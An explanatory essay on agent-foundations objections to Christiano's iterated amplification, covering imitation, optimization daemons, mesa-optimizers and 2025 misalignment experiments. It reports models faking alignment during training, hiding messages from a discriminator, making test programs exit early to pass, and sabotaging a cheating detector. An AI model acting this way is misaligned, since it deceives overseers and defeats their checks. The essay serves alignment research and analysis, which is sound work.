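# Objections to Iterated Amplification from Agent-Foundations Researchers

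## What iterated amplification proposes and who disputed it

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems that can do more than people can and still try to do what people want. The researcher Paul Christiano set it out in blog posts from about 2015 and developed it further at OpenAI. In this scheme, a person works on a hard question with the help of many copies of a weak AI assistant. A new assistant then learns to reproduce the group's answers, the person goes back to work with copies of the new assistant, and the cycle repeats. Researchers at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of very capable AI, argued that the scheme could not work, or could not stay safe if it did. Eliezer Yudkowsky was the most prominent of them. Christiano replied, and the argument continued for years in blog posts and comment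 threads.

Iterated amplification starts from the problem that a machine-learning system needs some signal of how well it is doing. A program can work out who won a game of Go, and a person can supply the right label for a photograph. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point to tasks for which neither kind of signal is available, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these jobs, or take in enough of them to judge how someone else is doing. Developers then tend to fall back on something they can measure. A system trained to maximize the satisfaction that users report, for example, may learn to manipulate the users or keep up false appearances, so that the reports no longer reflect any real benefit. Iterated amplification would build the missing signal from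 easier judgments that a person can still make.

### The loop

Write H for the person and A[0] for the first, weak assistant. Amplify(H, A[0]) is the group made up of H and many copies of A[0], and it can answer harder questions than H or A[0] alone. The group is slow and expensive to run, so the next step, distillation, trains one fast model to behave as the group behaves. The whole scheme is a single line that repeats:

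A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H takes part in every round. Only the assistant changes.

Suppose H is asked whether a heat pump or a gas boiler would cost less to run in a particular house. The current assistant, A[n], can answer simple factual questions and do sums but cannot plan a calculation. H does not know the answer but can see what it depends on, so H asks separate copies of A[n] a few small questions. One copy reports that the house needs 12,000 kilowatt-hours of heat a year. Another reports that the boiler turns 90% of the energy in gas into heat, another that the heat pump delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity, and another that gas costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour and electricity 30. Two more copies calculate that the boiler would use about 13,333 kilowatt-hours of gas a year, costing $1,333, and the heat pump 4,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, costing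 $1,200. H answers that the heat pump is cheaper by roughly $130 a year.

That question and its answer become one training example. After training on many such examples from different subjects, A[n+1] answers questions like it directly, without a person or sub-questions. In the next round, H can give the heat-pump question to a single copy of A[n+1] as one small part of working out whether a town should keep repairing its gas pipes.

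In the version that Christiano and colleagues implemented, A[0] is a random model. Its answers don't help H in the first round, so H answers only what H can answer unaided. A[1] learns to copy H on these easy questions, and later rounds build on that. Because H's time is scarce, the team also trains a second model, H′, to predict which sub-questions H would ask and how H would combine the answers. H′ then produces most of the training examples. It needs far fewer examples than A does because it only has to learn how to divide a question and recombine the answers.

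Some arithmetic gives an idea of the scale. If distillation lost nothing, A[1] would be worth one H, A[2] would be worth one H consulting k further copies of H, and A[n] would be worth a tree of

1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ = (kⁿ − 1)/(k − 1)

separate pieces of work by H. With ten sub-questions to a question, six rounds come to 111,111 pieces. Nobody ever has to assemble that team, because each round runs only one level of the tree. The trained model need not retrace the tree either. Christiano and colleagues expect that it may solve a problem in some quite different way from the person who divided it up, and they count this as an advantage, since treating a problem whole is often much more efficient. It also means that nobody can read the model's reasoning off the procedure that trained it.

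Iterated amplification most closely resembles AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which used a neural network to guide a search through possible moves, trained the network to predict the search's results, and then searched again with the improved network. The rules of Go determine who won, but amplification has no such outside check. What counts as a good answer is only implicit in the sub-questions H chooses and how H weighs the replies.

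Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written program stood in for the person. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on the correct answers, which showed that training could remain stable even though the target changed as the model improved. They said the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can break down interesting real tasks. When Christiano and Amodei announced the work for OpenAI in October 2018, they described their exploration of the method as preliminary. Most of the dispute with MIRI therefore concerned a theoretical design.

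The word "distill" covers two different procedures, and much of the dispute depends on which one a speaker means. In the simpler one, the new model learns to predict what the group would say. Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher, called this imitative amplification in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). In the other, the group acts as an overseer, scoring what the model does during training, and the model learns to score well.

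In *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, Alex Zhu calls it a common misconception that the scheme relies on imitation alone. Zhu writes that imitation gets the new model started, but most of the safety comes from oversight. The group picks some of the model's actions at random, questions it about its reasons in as much detail as it wants, and penalizes it heavily for any sign of working against its operators. The group must be able to tell when the model is deceiving it, so each round must produce a model stronger than its predecessor but weaker than the group that trains it, which Zhu describes as two steps forward and one step back.

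### The argument that it stays safe

Christiano uses "aligned" in a narrow sense. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he defined it as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". An aligned assistant can still be incompetent or misinformed. The case for the safety of amplification is then a proof by induction with three premises:

1. A[0] is aligned.
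2. If A[n] is aligned, then Amplify(H, A[n]) is aligned.
3. If Amplify(H, A[n]) is aligned, then A[n+1] is aligned.

If all three hold, every assistant in the series is aligned, however capable. The logic is sound, so the scheme can fail at the start, when H and the copies combine, or in training.

An untrained A[0] is harmless because it can do nothing, so the first safety concern is the earliest useful assistant. Zhu suggests a question-answering system that knows a lot about the world but has strictly limited time to think, which would leave it too weak to do anything dangerous without the overseer noticing. This assumption fails if a system capable enough to help H can already fool H.

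A group of well-meaning assistants can do something none of its members wanted. Zhu gives the case of an operator who wants to raise YouTube's revenue. One set of assistants proposes raising the number of views, and another set, not knowing why the views are wanted, raises the number by counting every view three times. Christiano does not claim that a group of aligned members is automatically aligned. He gave his own version of the inductive argument in his replies to a critique Yudkowsky wrote in March 2018, which MIRI published with those replies inserted in the text. He would build weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding harmful optimization, and repeat.

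Zhu describes combining copies of a model safely as an open problem with two parts. The group has to be more reliable than its members and harder to derail with a strange input. The simplest way to improve reliability is to have the copies vote. If each copy is right 80% of the time and the copies err independently, a majority of five is right about 94% of the time. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, in which case voting improves reliability much less.

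A model may match the group on every question in the training set and still differ from it elsewhere. It may also contain an inner optimizer, an unintended product of training that pursues a goal of its own. Small losses matter because the loop repeats. If each round had a 99% chance of keeping the assistant aligned, and failures were never repaired, the chance of it staying aligned through 100 rounds would be about 37%.

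Christiano's answer to this kind of drift is to preserve corrigibility from round to round, meaning a disposition to accept correction, keep the operators informed and leave them in control. Zhu reports that he has two intuitions about it. The first is that corrigibility has a simple core, which a model could learn without knowing human values in detail. The second is that a somewhat corrigible agent will want to become more so. If the second is right, errors shrink from one round to the next and the 37% figure is far too pessimistic. Nobody had shown that it was right, and Zhu adds that Christiano would be much more pessimistic about the whole agenda if it were wrong.

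In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that "preserving alignment" is not a well-defined idea. He observed that most systems are aligned only within limits. A spam filter, for example, serves its user well as long as it has no influence over who sends what. Armstrong grants that some process could probably ensure that A[n+1] behaves as well as A[n] on the same tasks and with the same options. But the loop is meant to give A[n+1] harder tasks and wider options, and good behaviour on the old range does not imply good behaviour on the new one. This seems right as a point about the proof. Premises 2 and 3 have to cover tasks and powers that no earlier round has tried, and any defence of them has to explain why good behaviour should extend that far.

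### Two research programmes and the people in them

MIRI's research programme is called agent foundations. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that testing alone, however extensive, would not justify trusting an AI system smarter than people. Its designers would also need a formal understanding of what problem the system solves and why it should be expected to solve it. Soares and Fallenstein compared the state of the field to chess before Claude Shannon. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe could argue intelligently that no machine could play chess, because he lacked the idea of searching a tree of moves backwards from the end. Shannon supplied that idea in a 1950 paper, and practical programs came later. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar advance for agents in general. They proposed to study how an agent should reason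 about a world that contains it, what ideal decision-making is, how to be uncertain about mathematical facts one has not had time to work out, and how to trust a successor smarter than oneself. MIRI gave the document its present title in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda that its researchers were about to start work on. Taylor and colleagues (2016) wrote that agenda, which dealt with advanced machine-learning systems.

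Christiano's programme, prosaic alignment, is named for the possibility that people will build very powerful AI by scaling up existing kinds of machine learning, without learning anything fundamentally new about the nature of intelligence. Christiano wanted methods that would work in that case and reduce performance so little that competing developers would have no reason to skip them. Zhu describes the aim as limited. The assistants would be about as capable as unaligned rivals and would only try to help their operators. People would still have to prevent wars and settle what is ultimately valuable, though with better help.

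Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and joined OpenAI, where he came to lead the language model alignment team. He later moved to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and was a research fellow there throughout. Jessica Taylor, first author of the 2016 agenda, was a MIRI researcher when she examined Christiano's early proposals. Nate Soares was MIRI's executive director for most of the period, and Scott Garrabrant researched agent foundations there. Wei Dai and John Wentworth worked independently. Dai followed Christiano's blog closely and questioned him in the comments over several years, often as an interested sceptic. Wentworth joined in later, with a view closer to MIRI's of what research the problem needs.

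Their objections fall into four groups. First, the critics doubted that anyone could safely train a learner strong enough to copy a person faithfully, and Yudkowsky thought such copying was harder than outperforming the person. Second, they doubted that many workers who each see one small piece of a problem could together understand something that none of them understands, or that each worker's good intentions would carry over to the whole system. Third, they held that really useful thinking requires generating many possible plans and choosing those whose predicted consequences score best, and that such a search brings back the dangers amplification tries to avoid. Finally, they suspected that the scheme only moves the hard part of alignment into assumptions where it is harder to see, such as that corrigibility can be learned or that an overseer can always tell why a model acted as it did.

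## 2015 to 2017: Can a learner strong enough to predict people be trusted?

In iterated amplification, a trained model stands in for a person, and in later rounds for a person working with assistants. While Christiano was still working out the scheme, he and Yudkowsky argued about whether any model could do that safely. Much of the early argument took place on Arbital, a website for explanatory writing that Yudkowsky helped found.

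### Copying a person

Christiano used the word "copycat" for an agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, he wrote that its main attraction is that it never does anything the user wouldn't do. A copycat won't plot to take over the world unless its user would. Machine learning systems also commonly copy people. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) pointed out that object-recognition systems copy the people who label pictures, and translation systems copy translators.

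In December 2015 Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed over how accurately an AI system had to copy a person. Christiano began with what Yudkowsky called a genie, an AI system that takes short-term orders from a person, carries them out cautiously and lets the person check its plans. He then imagined a "pseudo-genie" that consults the person only occasionally and otherwise predicts what the person would say and acts as if the person had said it. Christiano claimed that, given a sensible person, the pseudo-genie could cause a catastrophe only if the genie would have caused one too, or if the pseudo-genie made a prediction that was obviously and badly wrong.

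In *My weak claim is that the*, a comment titled with Christiano's own words, Yudkowsky (2015) replied that a prediction can look absurd to a person and still be reasonable given the data. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI can't. The person says "red" for each of the first nine, which hold red balls, so the AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white balls. The barrels stood for questions, especially philosophical ones, where a person's earlier answers don't determine the next.

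He worried more about small errors that add up. Suppose a person would make some important remark in one round out of every hundred. A system that always picks the likeliest reply would never make the remark, yet it would be right about whether the person makes it in 99% of rounds. If the rounds are independent, a real person would make the remark at least once in 100 rounds with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A system that instead drew its replies at random, in proportion to their probability, would make the remark as often as the person does. But it would have to estimate the 1% correctly, and data are scarcest for rare remarks.

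Christiano accepted that there would be errors but thought most would be harmless. In his view, a catastrophe requires an intelligent search for ends that nobody wants, and errors in predicting a person don't create such a search. He thought a pseudo-genie could predict that its user wouldn't order something that kills the user without understanding human values in detail. He also suggested training a classifier to catch any instruction that the user had even a 1% chance of objecting to vigorously. Yudkowsky thought Christiano had the difficulty backwards. To him, getting a cautious genie to make a burrito seemed far easier than predicting what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society.

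Christiano also had doubts about copycats, for a different reason. *Against mimicry* describes a person training a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in three seconds in 95% of attempts and drops them in the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. If the robot stacks the blocks in a fraction s of attempts, the chance that it and the person do the same thing on a given attempt is 0.05 × (1 − s), so it matches the person most often by always failing. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, is also lowest for a robot that always fails. Taken from the robot's behaviour to the person's, it is ln 20, about 3, for that robot and infinite for one that ever stacks the blocks, because the person never stacks them slowly.

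The user would much prefer the slow success, but the person never demonstrates it. Christiano concluded that no real system is guaranteed to do only what its user would do, because every real system approximates the user and its behavior depends on how it does so. He later explained that he had mostly been thinking of a model imitating an amplified group, where the gap between the model and the group is part of the design.

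Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares two ways of training the copier. In the first, a second model tries to tell the copier's answers from a person's, and the copier scores by fooling it. This catches failures that are easy to check, such as leaving a Sudoku unsolved when people always solve theirs. It misses anything the second model can't detect. For example, a copier meant to produce photographs of cat drawings could hide messages in them. In the second method, called retrodiction, the copier states a probability for each possible answer and is scored on the probability it gave the person's real answer. Hiding messages earns nothing, because only the person's answers count. But it's hard to tell from the score whether the copier is any good in absolute terms. Developers now pretrain language models this way, on text that people wrote.

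Christiano tried to repair this in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also on Arbital. An AI system, Arthur, tries to pass for a person, Hugh, while a second AI system, Eva, guesses which of them produced a piece of work. Hugh also tries to pass for Arthur, but he must still do the task properly. In the blocks example, Hugh would start stacking slowly, and Arthur could then copy a success. Arthur can learn only what he and Hugh can both do in ways that Eva can't tell apart. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, neither can imitate the other, so Arthur learns nothing even though both can move.

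Christiano was reassured that every player in this game is trying to win at guessing or being guessed, and none is trying to change the world. Only Hugh's decisions steer towards outcomes. This is true of how the players are scored, and it makes a carefully engineered catastrophe less likely. But the scoring doesn't determine how Arthur earns a high score, and Arthur may have to plan in order to produce what Hugh would produce on a hard problem.

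### The 2017 exchange

Christiano described this difficulty himself, in a comment summarizing what he took to be MIRI's argument. People working on a hard problem keep choosing what to look at next and which approach to drop, based on what they expect to result. This is a form of plan search. Some things people do don't need it, and Christiano mentioned a rule of thumb that a network can directly learn anything a person can do in a tenth of a second. That rule doesn't cover predicting someone who thinks for a week. So a designer who claims to need "just" a good predictor of people may not have simplified the problem. The predictor will probably contain plan search, and if the designer didn't build it in, training will have produced a version that nobody understands.

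Christiano thought this was mostly right. One might hope that a predictor would work out the person's aim and then use its own planning ability to pursue it. That would be harmless, but one would have to know how the predictor plans to be confident of it.

Late in 2017 the argument moved to Facebook, where Yudkowsky gave what he called an oversimplified account of the disagreement. He wrote that Christiano treats "learn this function" as a basic operation that machine learning performs more and more faithfully, and looks for ways to combine such operations into something aligned. Yudkowsky believed that once the learned black box is large enough, its contents will kill you. He argued that to predict complicated human judgments, training has to choose among hypotheses the size of a human mind, and that a process that can do this can also find a mind with its own aims, about as intelligent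 as a person. His example was natural selection, which selected genes for reproduction and produced people, who use their intelligence for many other things.

This makes the problem circular. Building an aligned helper requires a powerful learner, and that learner may already contain the danger the helper was supposed to guard against. Christiano might respond by training a million such learners and having them compete to predict best. Yudkowsky expected this to need exponentially more data in theory and to fail every time in practice, because the operators would be trying to outwit minds smarter than their own.

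Yudkowsky illustrated this with AIXI-tl, a mathematical model of an agent that draws on every program up to a given length and running time. One of those programs could make false predictions about actions the agent hasn't taken, because nobody ever checks them. It could use these predictions to steer the agent into a situation where success depends on reversing a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Only that program has the answer, because it set the puzzle, so the agent has to rely on it from then on. Yudkowsky thought the problem extended beyond AIXI-tl. In his view, once a hostile superintelligence is running anywhere in the system, the operators have almost certainly lost, so Christiano would never complete a single basic operation.

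Christiano accepted most of this description, and agreed that people who deal with an arbitrarily large black box will die. But he didn't expect anyone to have to start there, because people can make an "aligned AI with IQ 199" before they try to make an "aligned AI with IQ 200". He argued that gradient descent, which trains a network through many small adjustments, will almost necessarily raise its intelligence continuously. The overseers would therefore always have an aligned system nearly as clever as the one in training, and their task would be to preserve alignment from each system to the next. He added that this doesn't make the problem easy.

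Buck Shlegeris, who later co-authored the 2018 amplification paper with Christiano, then guessed how Yudkowsky would answer. He thought Yudkowsky would agree that an aligned system of IQ 199 would be very useful for building the next one, but would say that nobody is likely to have it. Even a dim aligned system would require a learner so powerful that it's liable to produce inner optimizers. And a chain of assistants, each imitating a slightly smarter one, would probably lose to a competitor who trained the IQ 200 system directly.

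Christiano answered the first point by saying that amplification starts from a subhuman AI much like the ones that already existed. He argued that anyone who thought the first step was impossible should therefore be willing to claim either that nobody could align existing systems or that those systems couldn't take part in amplification. He answered the second point with the example of AlphaGo Zero, which had reached the top level of Go through a similar loop. He was most worried about inner optimizers, which he had discussed under the mild label "reliability", and about the possibility that no way of combining aligned systems preserves their alignment.

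Shlegeris responded with his understanding of Yudkowsky's view, which was that existing neural networks would help little with amplification. On this view, breaking down human tasks looked extremely hard. Networks would need attention, memory and hierarchical planning to do it, and inner optimizers would come with those additions. Christiano thought breaking a question into pieces was one of the easier kinds of amplification and would probably work with the models of the day. He asked Shlegeris to be more exact about what couldn't be done.

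Much of this dispute depends on distinguishing how capable the current model is from how capable a mind the training process could find if it continued. Christiano's induction relies on the current model's capability, because overseers can catch the model in training as long as it is weak. Yudkowsky's argument relies on what training could eventually find, and also on the premise that a learner becomes dangerous before it becomes useful. Events have favoured Christiano on that premise, since neural networks with attention gradually became able to answer small questions well enough to help with a great deal of human work. The other half of Shlegeris's answer is still open, because he thought Yudkowsky would expect unintended aims to appear in these same networks.

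### Natural selection and breeding

The comparison with natural selection is older than the Facebook exchange. The LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces a similar idea to a mailing-list post by Wei Dai and dates the Arbital page on the subject to probably 2016. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* warns that although people turned out more humane than the natural selection that made them, a mind that emerged by accident from an AI's own optimization would have no particular tendency to do the same.

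The human case shows that selecting hard for one result can produce an intelligent creature that wants something else. But it's a single case, and natural selection couldn't plan ahead, look inside its creatures or change the test when they went astray. Developers can do all three to some degree. Christiano based his 2022 reply on this difference. He called natural selection a relatively weak analogy and proposed animal breeding instead, which repeats the IQ 199 argument with breeders as the overseers. If people bred other people for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thought, the results would probably be friendly and correctable across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the currently friendly people ran the programme with care at every stage, it might break down only at a level "very far beyond current human abilities".

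Yudkowsky and Soares returned to natural selection in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which devotes a chapter to the claim that training doesn't give a system the wants its makers intended. A critic wrote that Christiano's breeding argument, if right, was a huge blow to the book's structure, and that neither the chapter nor its supporting material answered it. A MIRI staff member replied with the example of a tiger's coat. Yudkowsky and Soares had not reviewed the reply, but the staff member thought it mostly represented MIRI's position. A tiger's coat only had to fool deer and other prey, which can't tell orange from green, so it could be bright orange. Likewise, developers who select a model for good behaviour constrain only what they know how to test. Dog breeders start from an animal whose traits they already know, and even they couldn't get bulldogs without breathing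 trouble.

Bulldogs are an example of how selecting for one trait may bring an unwanted one with it. Breeders could hear that the dogs struggled to breathe but kept choosing flat faces. The tiger's coat is closer to the case that matters for amplification, because the judge can't perceive the trait at all.

The critic had a stronger point about the staff member's other image, in which countless odd shapes can all pass the same test. Training isn't equally likely to produce every function that fits the data. Many different settings of a network's weights amount to the same simple function, so gradient descent tends to arrive at simple ones. Developers can also specify billions of examples of the behaviour they want, whereas no dog breeder could select for fluent English. The critic still saw a danger that the simplest function fitting the examples may not be the one the developers had in mind.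 The staff member accepted that the bias toward simple functions is real but thought it too weak to remove the problem, and held that anyone who trains such systems must first show that the tests cover everything important. I see no way to settle this disagreement by analogy, because it depends on what networks learn from particular data.

Others have read the human case as encouraging. The genome doesn't list what people should care about, yet people reliably grow up caring about other people, dogs and tasty food. So minds can come to value real things in the world, and Yudkowsky has listed getting an AI to do this among the problems nobody knows how to solve. But this doesn't show that a designer could choose what an AI values, and amplification requires a model that cares about what its operators want.

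### How a hidden aim could survive training

Christiano's breeding programme fails if an unfriendly candidate can behave like a friendly one for as long as the breeders are watching. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik and colleagues, 2019), written partly at MIRI, analyses when that should happen and replaces the talk of daemons with defined terms. The base optimizer is the training process, such as gradient descent, and the base objective is the criterion it uses to score models. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that do best by an objective it represents internally, called the mesa-objective. Training selects for the mesa-objective only indirectly, through the model's behaviour. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Mesa-Optimization* entry, the two objectives will typically differ even if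 the base objective is exactly what the developers want.

This splits alignment into two problems. Outer alignment is the match between what the developers want and the base objective, and inner alignment is the match between the base objective and the mesa-objective. A model can lack inner alignment and still score perfectly in training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a robot trained to clean floors that has instead learned the objective of getting dust into its vacuum cleaner. On a dusty floor it behaves just as a robot that wanted clean floors would, but in a room with a potted plant it vacuums up the soil.

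A more worrying case is a model that behaves well because it is in training, which "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls deceptive alignment. The model must care about what happens after the next adjustment to its weights, understand that training is selecting it for some objective, and expect the threat of modification to end. Suppose a model wants to leave a maze by door B, but its trainers reward door A. It will go through one maze in training and ten afterwards. If it takes door B in training, the trainers correct it, and it leaves by door B only once. If it takes door A in training, as the trainers want, it can leave by door B all ten times afterwards.

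In amplification, the distillation step could fail this way without anyone noticing, however good the amplified group is. Christiano's reply depends on the group being able to see why the model took door A, and a slightly cleverer overseer doesn't help if it sees only which door the model took. The definitions cover only models that search explicitly for ways to satisfy a stored objective, but a model could also persistently pursue something unwanted through habits that involve no such search.

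*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects this and five other arguments that an advanced imitator of people would threaten human survival, including some it traces to Yudkowsky and one it traces to Christiano. Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, the ideal agent behind Yudkowsky's story of the hash puzzle. Cohen and Hutter start from the premise that training a model to imitate people pushes it to become indistinguishable from them, and people are not an extinction risk of that kind. They think anyone who describes how this could go wrong should carefully defend every step. That is a fair demand for pure imitation. Their argument is less reassuring about amplification, where the model may be copying a very large group and, in the version Christiano preferred, an overseer also scores what the model does.

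### Experiments on unintended aims

Two experiments from 2025 bear on whether today's training can produce aims that nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exchanges in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. When they then asked it a selected set of open-ended questions on other subjects, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never did. The effect vanished when the training examples kept the same code but had the user ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class.

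So the model had learned more from the examples than how to write bad code, and what it learned depended on the intention the examples implied. The 20% is an average over hand-picked questions, most of which the model answered normally. It had picked up something more like a tendency than a steady aim, and it could have produced these results without planning.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues, came closer to Yudkowsky's worry. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early so that the test harness counts it as a pass. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat,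 as they intended. At the same point in training, it also got worse on every test of broader misconduct, although they had not trained it to misbehave in these ways. When asked in a coding session to help build a tool for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When simply asked about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in half of its responses.

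Anthropic's researchers had taught the model how to cheat and picked tasks that rewarded cheating, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens on its own. It does show unrequested sabotage arising in ordinary training tasks. The researchers also tried to repair the model with further training on chat-style conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. This is a practical example of the tiger's coat, because the correction changed only the behaviour it tested.

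The researchers had more success when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its broader misconduct fell by 75–90%. Changing what the examples implied had a large and predictable effect on what the model became, which favours the critic's view over the image of countless odd shapes. The result also favours Christiano's analogy of breeders, who are supposed to notice a bad trait and change the programme. But the researchers could notice the trait here because the model wrote out its reasoning in plain words and was poor at hiding its behaviour.

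## Spring 2018: Can parts that do not understand the whole make it safe?

Even if a developer managed to build a trustworthy copy of a sensible person, amplification would set thousands of copies to work on a question too hard for any one of them. Yudkowsky opened *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (March 2018) by doubting that the copies' good intentions would carry over to the group. His general complaint was that Christiano's reply to one objection tended to make another worse, so he couldn't see any single version of the scheme that worked, though he added that he might be criticizing a straw man. Christiano thought the difficulties were legitimate and largely accepted Yudkowsky's account of them, but not his account of what Christiano believed at the time.

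### The Chinese Room bureaucracy

Yudkowsky had earlier pressed Christiano to describe what the group would look like before it was distilled into a single model. By Yudkowsky's account, Christiano described people who each live for one day and pass around the phone numbers of other workers, none of whom has any idea of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", which Christiano seemed to find amusing but perhaps not inappropriate.

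The name comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows a huge set of instructions for handling slips of paper with Chinese characters on them. The slips he passes out are sensible replies to the slips that came in. Since the man doesn't understand Chinese, Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding it. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, but he was more interested in a case where the slips are an order at a restaurant. The man can't ask for the dish he likes, because he doesn't know which slip stands for which dish.

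Yudkowsky made the same point about alignment. An agent's good intentions apply only to things it understands, so if a large group understands something that none of its members does, the members' good intentions don't apply to it. This argument holds whether or not the room really understands Chinese, because it requires only that the room's behaviour depends on facts the man can't see.

A firm bills each of 4,738 customers 2,916 cents and wants to know the total. Twenty-three clerks work it out from a rulebook. Sixteen of them each receive one digit from each number, look up the product in a table and send it to a numbered desk. The other seven each sit at one of the desks, add up what arrives, write down the last digit and pass the rest to the next desk, except that the clerk at the last desk writes down the whole sum. The clerk at the fourth desk, for example, receives 24, 7, 27 and 16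 from the tables and 12 from the third desk, adds them to get 86, writes 6 and passes on 8. Together the desks produce 13,816,008, the correct total in cents, so the firm is owed $138,160.08. No clerk knows what the number is for, or that anyone is multiplying.

Now suppose someone adds a line to the rulebook that tells the fourth clerk to add 1 before writing anything down. The clerk gets 87 and writes 7, and the total comes out $10 too high. Even if all twenty-three clerks are honest, they follow the corrupted rulebook as faithfully as the correct one, because the new line looks like every other line.

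Yudkowsky argued that giving the clerks some discretion wouldn't help much. He imagined good people operating the parts of a Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program by reading and writing one symbol at a time. He let them depart from the rules and write a different symbol whenever they saw fit. They still couldn't steer the machine, because they couldn't tell whether a different symbol would make the result better or worse. So he wanted Christiano to state a narrower assumption than "a system of aligned parts is aligned", one that was true and that the safety of the scheme could depend on.

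How far this argument applies depends on how much each worker understands, which amplification does not specify. In the heat-pump example, the person at the top knows why each sub-question matters and would notice if a copy reported that electricity was free. Workers become more like clerks as the designers reduce what each one sees. In what Christiano called low-bandwidth oversight, each worker might receive fewer than 100 bits of input, or about a dozen letters of text. This limit makes it harder for a message to manipulate the worker, but it also keeps the worker from learning much about the purpose of the work.

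### Hessian-free optimization

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name something that an amplified group couldn't do. Yudkowsky chose inventing Hessian-free optimization, a way of training a neural network that takes account of how the slope of its error changes as its weights change, without writing out the full table of those changes. That table, called the Hessian, would have a trillion entries for a network with a million weights.

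Under a quadratic approximation of the error, the best next step v solves Hv = −g, where g is the slope at the current weights and H is the Hessian. According to *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), the conjugate gradient method can solve this equation step by step using only products of H with single vectors, which a program can calculate without forming H. Each product takes at least as much computation as calculating the slope once. One update can need hundreds of them, which is why, according to *Improving Levenberg-Marquardt Algorithm for Neural Networks* (2022), people use the method less than ordinary gradient descent. Yudkowsky had already called his example slightly obsolete in 2018.

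He picked Hessian-free optimization because he knew of no everyday picture that conveys it. Someone who has never studied calculus can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but no comparable picture would let them use the method in an engineering design. Even if a good metaphor existed, someone without calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

His imaginary workers each run for at most one day in total. They start out knowing arithmetic and are clever enough to learn algebra by evening. He asked how a succession of them could arrive at Hessian-free optimization, unless they were jointly running an AI program that none of them understood. In that case each worker would be like an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine, and the dog's loyalty would make no difference to what the machine computes.

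Christiano replied that the obvious way to convince Yudkowsky was to run the experiment, though not on this example, since inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He also doubted that calculus was as much of a barrier as Yudkowsky thought. In the comments he argued that a group can divide among its members anything that people can formalize. For instance, one worker can learn the rule that the derivative of xⁿ is n·xⁿ⁻¹ and apply it to 5x³ to get 15x², and another can apply it again to get 30x. Neither has to know what a derivative is. On this view, intuition is mainly a faster way to get results that people could also get by following formal rules, and a large enough group can succeed with the slower method.

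This helps with the invention, but the workers are again following rules without understanding the whole. Christiano himself saw that people who handle a theory only by its formal rules may not be able to tell whether it just makes predictions or is itself a program pursuing a goal.

### How long each worker has

One commenter thought the answer depended on how long each worker lived. The commenter's example was the task of working out how to upload a human mind to a computer and run it 10,000 times faster. The commenter found it plausible that 100,000 scientists who each worked for a week, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. But the commenter didn't believe that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, even though together they would have about 10,000 times as many working hours. The commenter thought they could do it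 only as "human transistors", switches in a machine that none of them understands.

Newcomers have to absorb what others have found before they can add to it. If that takes two days, someone with a week has five days left for new work, and someone with ten minutes has no time for any.

Christiano answered that nobody has to absorb all of it. A group might hold a theory in the form "whatever satisfies both A and B", with one worker responsible for A and another for B. He asked what one person could do with knowledge that a group couldn't do with the same knowledge spread among its members. He granted one kind of case, which he credited to Wei Dai. Years of practice may give someone a skill that works only when they see the whole problem, as they did in training. Small questions can't draw that skill out, so the group would have to learn it again from the data. Christiano accepted this as long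 as workers who had never had the training could eventually learn it. He thought the real question was whether they could.

Another commenter objected that hard scientific problems don't divide into separate branches, because what one branch discovers changes what another should try. Christiano answered that a branch can rerun the entire other branch whenever it needs the result. Running the full tree this way would be extremely wasteful, but nobody does so because the trained model stands in for the lower levels. The waste does little harm to the scheme if, as it assumes, distillation can teach the model the result of all that repeated work.

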